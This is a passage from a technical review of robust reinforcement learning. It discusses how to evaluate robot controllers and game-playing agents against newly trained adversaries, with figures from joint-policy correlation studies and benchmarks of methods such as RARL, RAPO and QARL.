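2. Train new attackers against the frozen controller from several random seeds, with the same limits on the disturbance as in training and a stated number of simulated steps. Report the lowest average return that any attacker causes.
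3. Run the controller against adversaries from other training runs.
4. Change the simulator in ways that no adversary in the game could, for example by delaying the robot's commands or changing its mass.
5. When comparing methods, give each one the same total number of simulated steps and the same tuning effort.

### What a trained attacker can show

Let $\theta$ be the frozen controller and $\hat\omega_1, \dots, \hat\omega_n$ the attackers. Then

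$$\min_{\omega}\ h(\theta,\omega) \ \le\ \min_{i}\ h(\theta,\hat\omega_i)$$

The test measures only an upper bound on the true worst-case return. If a robot always leans north, and the attacker starts with a north wind and never tries a south wind, the test gives a return of 10 even though the true worst case is 0. The test can therefore prove that a controller is exploitable, but not that it is robust.

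Training several attackers from different random seeds makes it less likely that the test will miss the worst disturbance. If each attacker independently has a 30% chance of finding it, five attackers all miss it with probability $0.7^5$, or about 17%, and ten all miss it with probability about 3%. Real attackers that use the same learning algorithm may miss the same disturbances, so it helps to vary the algorithm too. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions as well as for winning, and this attack succeeded more often than one that used PPO alone. A tester can also add disturbances that need no training, such as a constant push in each direction.

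More training doesn't always produce a stronger attacker. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, found that attackers' average return against one group of victims began to fall after about 20 million steps. A tester should therefore save copies of each attacker during training and use the most damaging one. Plotting the controller's lowest return so far against the number of attack steps shows whether the budget was large enough, since a curve that is still falling at the end means that more steps were needed.

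Picking the lowest of many noisy averages makes the controller look more exploitable than it is. If 15 attackers each reduce the controller's true average return to 2,000, and each measured average has a standard error of 100, the lowest of the 15 will typically be about 1,830. Running the selected attacker again on fresh episodes and using only the new average removes this bias.

A very low return may also come from a disturbance that no controller could withstand. To check, the tester can train a new controller against only the attacker that produced it, much as FARR does for each condition. If the new controller also does badly, either the limits on the attacker are too loose or the new controller's training failed.

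Upper bounds on worst-case return do not always rank two controllers correctly. If the attackers reduce controller A's return to 2,000 and controller B's to 1,500, A may still have the lower true worst case, because it might be harder to train attackers against A. Using several attack methods reduces the risk of a wrong ranking but can't rule it out.

### Joint-policy correlation

Training attackers takes a lot of simulation, while exchanging existing opponents only requires running them. Lanctot and colleagues introduced a measure for such exchanges, called joint-policy correlation. The researcher repeats the same training run with different random seeds, then runs every first player against every second player. Let $D$ be the mean return of the pairs that trained together and $O$ the mean return of the exchanged pairs. The average proportional loss is

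$$\frac{D-O}{D}$$

If $D = 3000$ and $O = 1200$, the loss is $1800/3000 = 0.6$, so the controller loses 60% of its return when it faces an adversary from another run. Ten training runs give 10 pairings for $D$ and 90 for $O$.

Lanctot and colleagues measured this loss in laser tag, a grid-world game where players score by hitting each other with a light beam. They compared independent learners, which treat the other player as part of the environment, with ten-level deep cognitive hierarchies, the parallel version of PSRO. The maps get larger from small2 to small4.

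| Map | Independent learners | Hierarchy, full mixture | Hierarchy, highest-level policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 0.342 | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| small3 | 0.625 | 0.082 | 0.27 |
| small4 | 0.717 | 0.150 | 0.118 |

Independent learners lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their return, and the hierarchy reduced the loss on every map. (The first two small3 figures don't match the mean returns beside them, which give 0.607 and 0.131.) Lanctot and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the mixture still matters after training. That holds on two maps, but on small4 the single policy lost less than the mixture. Most of the gain on small4 came from the first few levels. The loss was 0.246 with three levels, 0.156 with five and 0.150 with ten.

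For this measure, Lanctot and colleagues add the two players' returns, which works because their version of laser tag is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum disturbance game, that sum is always zero, so the tester has to use the controller's return alone.

The ratio also depends on how the designer sets the reward. Giving the controller an extra point per step for 1,000 steps would raise $D$ to 4,000 and $O$ to 2,200 in the earlier example. The loss would drop from 0.6 to 0.45 without any change in behaviour. A controller with $D = 1000$ and $O = 950$ has a loss of only 0.05, but one with $D = 3000$ and $O = 2400$ earns far more against unfamiliar adversaries despite its loss of 0.2. A tester should report $D$ and $O$ as well as the ratio.

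A loss near zero doesn't show that a controller is robust. In a game where the players only collected apples, independent learners lost just 0.3% of their return, presumably because they hardly affected each other. Weak adversaries would produce the same result in a disturbance game. Like RAP's exchange test, the measure is also limited because it averages over opponents that never trained against the controller under test.

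### Equal training and tuning

Population methods can use much more simulation than the main policy's step count suggests. In Czempin and Gleave's experiments, each of $n$ opponents trains for as many steps as the main policy, so the total is $n+1$ times that number. A run with nine adversaries trains ten policies, compared with two in a single-adversary run.

The same amount of simulation would be enough for five single-adversary runs. A fair baseline could train five controllers in this way, attack each one, and keep the least exploitable. The simulation used in those attacks has to count towards the baseline's total, and the final comparison needs new attackers because the first set helped to choose the winner. If the population method still did better, its advantage would not come only from extra training. Each method's total should also include the simulation used to fill payoff tables,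 to test whether a condition is possible, and for anything else the method needs.

MixedNE-LD may have benefited from having more settings to choose from than its baselines. Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning runs and should not use the final tests to choose settings.

### Benchmarks with changed physics

Several later papers compare robust methods under changed physics, but they largely leave out population methods. Zouitine and colleagues tested TD3, an algorithm with no adversary, and four robust methods on five robots. They trained each for five million steps with ten random seeds, then varied three physical parameters per robot, such as friction and the masses of two body parts, over an evenly spaced grid. Scores in this table are scaled so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3, which searches for the worst physical parameters, scores 1.

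| Method | Worst case on the grid | Average over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomization had the best average, as expected, since it trains for the average. It also had a better worst case than RARL on the half-cheetah, hopper and walker. (The paper's text reverses this and names these three robots as the exceptions.) Compared with ordinary training, RARL improved the worst case but lowered the average.

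The overall scores are uncertain because they give equal weight to a humanoid task with very noisy results. M2TD3 scored 1.0 on that task, with a reported spread of 3.32. NR-MDP scored −2.22 on it, while its mean on the other four robots was about −0.18.

Zouitine and colleagues describe RAP and MixedNE-LD but did not run either. They describe M2TD3 with only one adversary, although the original version can keep several candidates, so its lead is not evidence that adversary populations help. Unlike NR-MDP, M2TD3 also trains on the kind of parameter changes that the test uses.

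Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, tested a closer rival to population training. Their method, RAPO, keeps a set of simulators with different physics and gives more weight to those in which the controller is expected to do badly. With $\rho_k$ for simulator $k$'s original weight and $h_k$ for the estimated value of the states it leads to, the new weight is

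$$w_k \ \propto\ \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}$$

Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and have estimated values of 10, 8 and 5. With $\beta = 0.5$, their new weights are 6%, 17% and 77%. RAPO adjusts $\beta$ to keep the weights within a set distance of the original ones. The weights form a mixed strategy over simulators, with the same exponential form as the regularised equilibria in the theory of Langevin methods. RAPO computes them directly instead of training a population of adversaries. It also makes the training targets more pessimistic by giving more weight to bad next states.

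Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with ordinary PPO, domain randomization, RARL and EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst randomized episodes. On a simulated walker, they scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5. RAPO roughly matched PPO between 0.8 and 1.2 and had much higher returns outside that range. Removing either part of RAPO made it less robust there, and removing both caused the steepest drop. This suggests that training more often on difficult physics helps. However, the test did not include RAP, so the results don't establish whether weighting simulators works better than training several adversaries.

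They also tested a simulated drone that carries a load on a cable. They used a heavier load and a longer cable than in training, and drew random forces and torques from ranges twice as large.

| Method | Tracking error, cm | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 13.9 | 16% |
| RARL | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking error leaves out episodes that ended in a crash, so it excludes the worst runs of the other four methods. Kim and Sreenath report crash rates over 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the percentages probably combine several sets of episodes. At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could still be as high as 14% after 20 episodes without a crash, or 3% after 100.

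Kim and Sreenath matched the methods' rollout budgets and network sizes, but RAPO needs more computation per step because it also runs the set of simulators to determine its weights and targets. If the matched budgets exclude those extra runs, RAPO used more simulation than the other methods.

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, keep a single adversary but vary how well it plays during training. Their method, QARL, adds a bonus for random behaviour to the adversary's objective. At first the bonus is so large that the adversary acts at random, which lets the controller learn the basic task. Training then lowers the bonus as the controller improves, until the adversary only tries to do damage.

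Reddi and colleagues report that QARL outperformed RARL and related baselines on simulated walking and navigation tasks. They single out MixedNE-LD as one of two earlier attempts to stabilise RARL that share their aim. If gradually strengthening one adversary works better than sampling noisy weights, the difficulty of the early opponents may matter more than their variety. QARL's adversary redraws its action at every step, so the result is weak evidence about mixtures that keep one policy for a whole episode. QARL does give another reason to test with new attackers, because a run that stopped before the bonus reached zero would have trained against a partly random adversary and could still show a high return.

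In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the widest comparison. Their library has 17 robust methods, including RARL and domain randomization but not RAP, MixedNE-LD or PSRO. They trained each method with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per test condition. They scaled scores using fixed reference returns for each task. Over 220 conditions, 14 robust methods scored higher on average than six standard ones. The lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. Each method used its own prescribed training budget, so differences in training may account for part of the lead.

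Methods did not reliably do best on the type of change they were designed for. Domain randomization scored highest under changed physics and under delays. A method that trains against false observations scored highest under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. When Chen and colleagues combined several changes, the strongest methods earned less than half of their normal score. On the hopper, delays alone reduced their scores by about two thirds. Engineers should therefore test controllers under delays and combinations of changes, even if the training adversary could produce neither.

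A controller can also earn a high return while behaving unsafely. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, domain randomization matched the 99.6% performance of a method designed for safety. But the safety method stayed within the limit on joint violations in 84% of episodes, while domain randomization never did.

None of these benchmarks shows conclusively whether populations help. RAP did badly when Dong and colleagues compared it with ROLAH using new attackers, but their version of RAP differed from the original in ways that may have hurt it. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training (2024)* describes RRLS and a similar suite, Robust-Gymnasium, as young libraries with limited adoption, so a standard comparison may take some time to emerge.

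### New attackers in competitive games

The most detailed tests of population training against new attackers come from two-player games. In earlier work, Adam Gleave and others trained attackers that beat victims in simulated robot contests with 3% as many training steps as the victims. Some attackers won by falling over and curling into a ball, which confused the victim but would be a poor tactic against most opponents. Training the victim further against an attacker made it resist that attacker but not a new one.

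Czempin and Gleave tested whether training against a population of opponents would prevent exploitation. In laser tag, they trained victims by self-play or against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, with 25 million steps for each policy. They trained five victims per condition and three attackers per victim, each for up to 50 million steps. Their version of the game is zero-sum and both players have the same role, so its value is 0 and any attacker with a positive return has exploited its victim.

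On average, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps to beat the self-play victims. They needed almost twice as many to beat victims trained against 80 opponents, and the number generally rose with population size. Attackers that kept training still eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Attackers facing self-play victims got worse as training went on, which may be due more to unstable attacks than to robust victims.

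The defence also took about 2 billion training steps, 25 million each for the main policy and 80 opponents, while an attacker needed fewer than 30 million to win.

In the second game, Simple Push, an attacker tries to mislead its opponent about which of two landmarks is the real target. Training against two opponents made the victim much harder to exploit than self-play did, and using up to 16 gave no clear further benefit. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the victim had before they did better than its training opponents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the useful population size depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push allows only a few.

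When RAP used more than three adversaries, returns on the hopper declined, perhaps because each adversary had less data. The work on RAP didn't test this explanation, but these experiments come close. Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent a full share of training, and robustness in laser tag generally kept improving up to 80 opponents. This fits the explanation, but the games differ too much to confirm it. Czempin and Gleave offer another, that small disturbances to a robot allow fewer kinds of attack than a contest between two players does.

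Retraining the victim against each new attacker in turn can cycle in the same way as training against a single adversary. Guo and colleagues show that this retraining can fail to converge even in simple zero-sum games.

Their own method, PATROL, instead aims for a Nash equilibrium. They prove that it converges to one in the limit of endless training, and that in two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum performance against any opponent. A policy trained for a finite time may still be some distance from equilibrium, and the theorem does not give a minimum return for it. PATROL did better than self-play and fictitious play against existing attacks, but the proof cannot replace testing the trained policy.

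*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go far better than people. The defences were training on hand-made attack positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the network's design. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on a known type, so the programs had learned to resist particular versions of an attack but not the attack in general.

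### From opponents to physical disturbances

The warning about known attacks applies to any frozen policy, including a robot controller. For this reason, Dong et al. trained new attackers against simulated robots when they tested ROLAH, and Liang et al. did the same when they tested GRAD.

The effect may not be the same size in robot control as in games, so it has to be measured by attacking the controller itself. An opponent in a game can move around, hide or behave strangely where the victim can see it, while a force adversary can only push within fixed limits. A robot controller might therefore have fewer weaknesses than a Go program if those limits are tight, but it could have more if they are loose or the adversary can push in many places.

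Measures of how much training an attacker needs are less useful for physical disturbances. If an attacker needs twice as many steps to beat a game program, a company can benefit by limiting how often outsiders play against it. But a gust that an attacker takes 30 million steps to find could hit the robot on its first day outdoors, so an engineer should care about the return under that gust and how often such gusts occur.

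An attack test can't estimate how often a disturbance will occur, because the attacker chooses disturbances for the damage they do. The engineer also needs measurements of real conditions. For example, the worst disturbance found may be a push that reverses direction 50 times a second. If wind records show that this never happens, a tighter limit on how fast the push can change would make the test more realistic. A milder but steady side wind may deserve more attention if the robot will face it every week.
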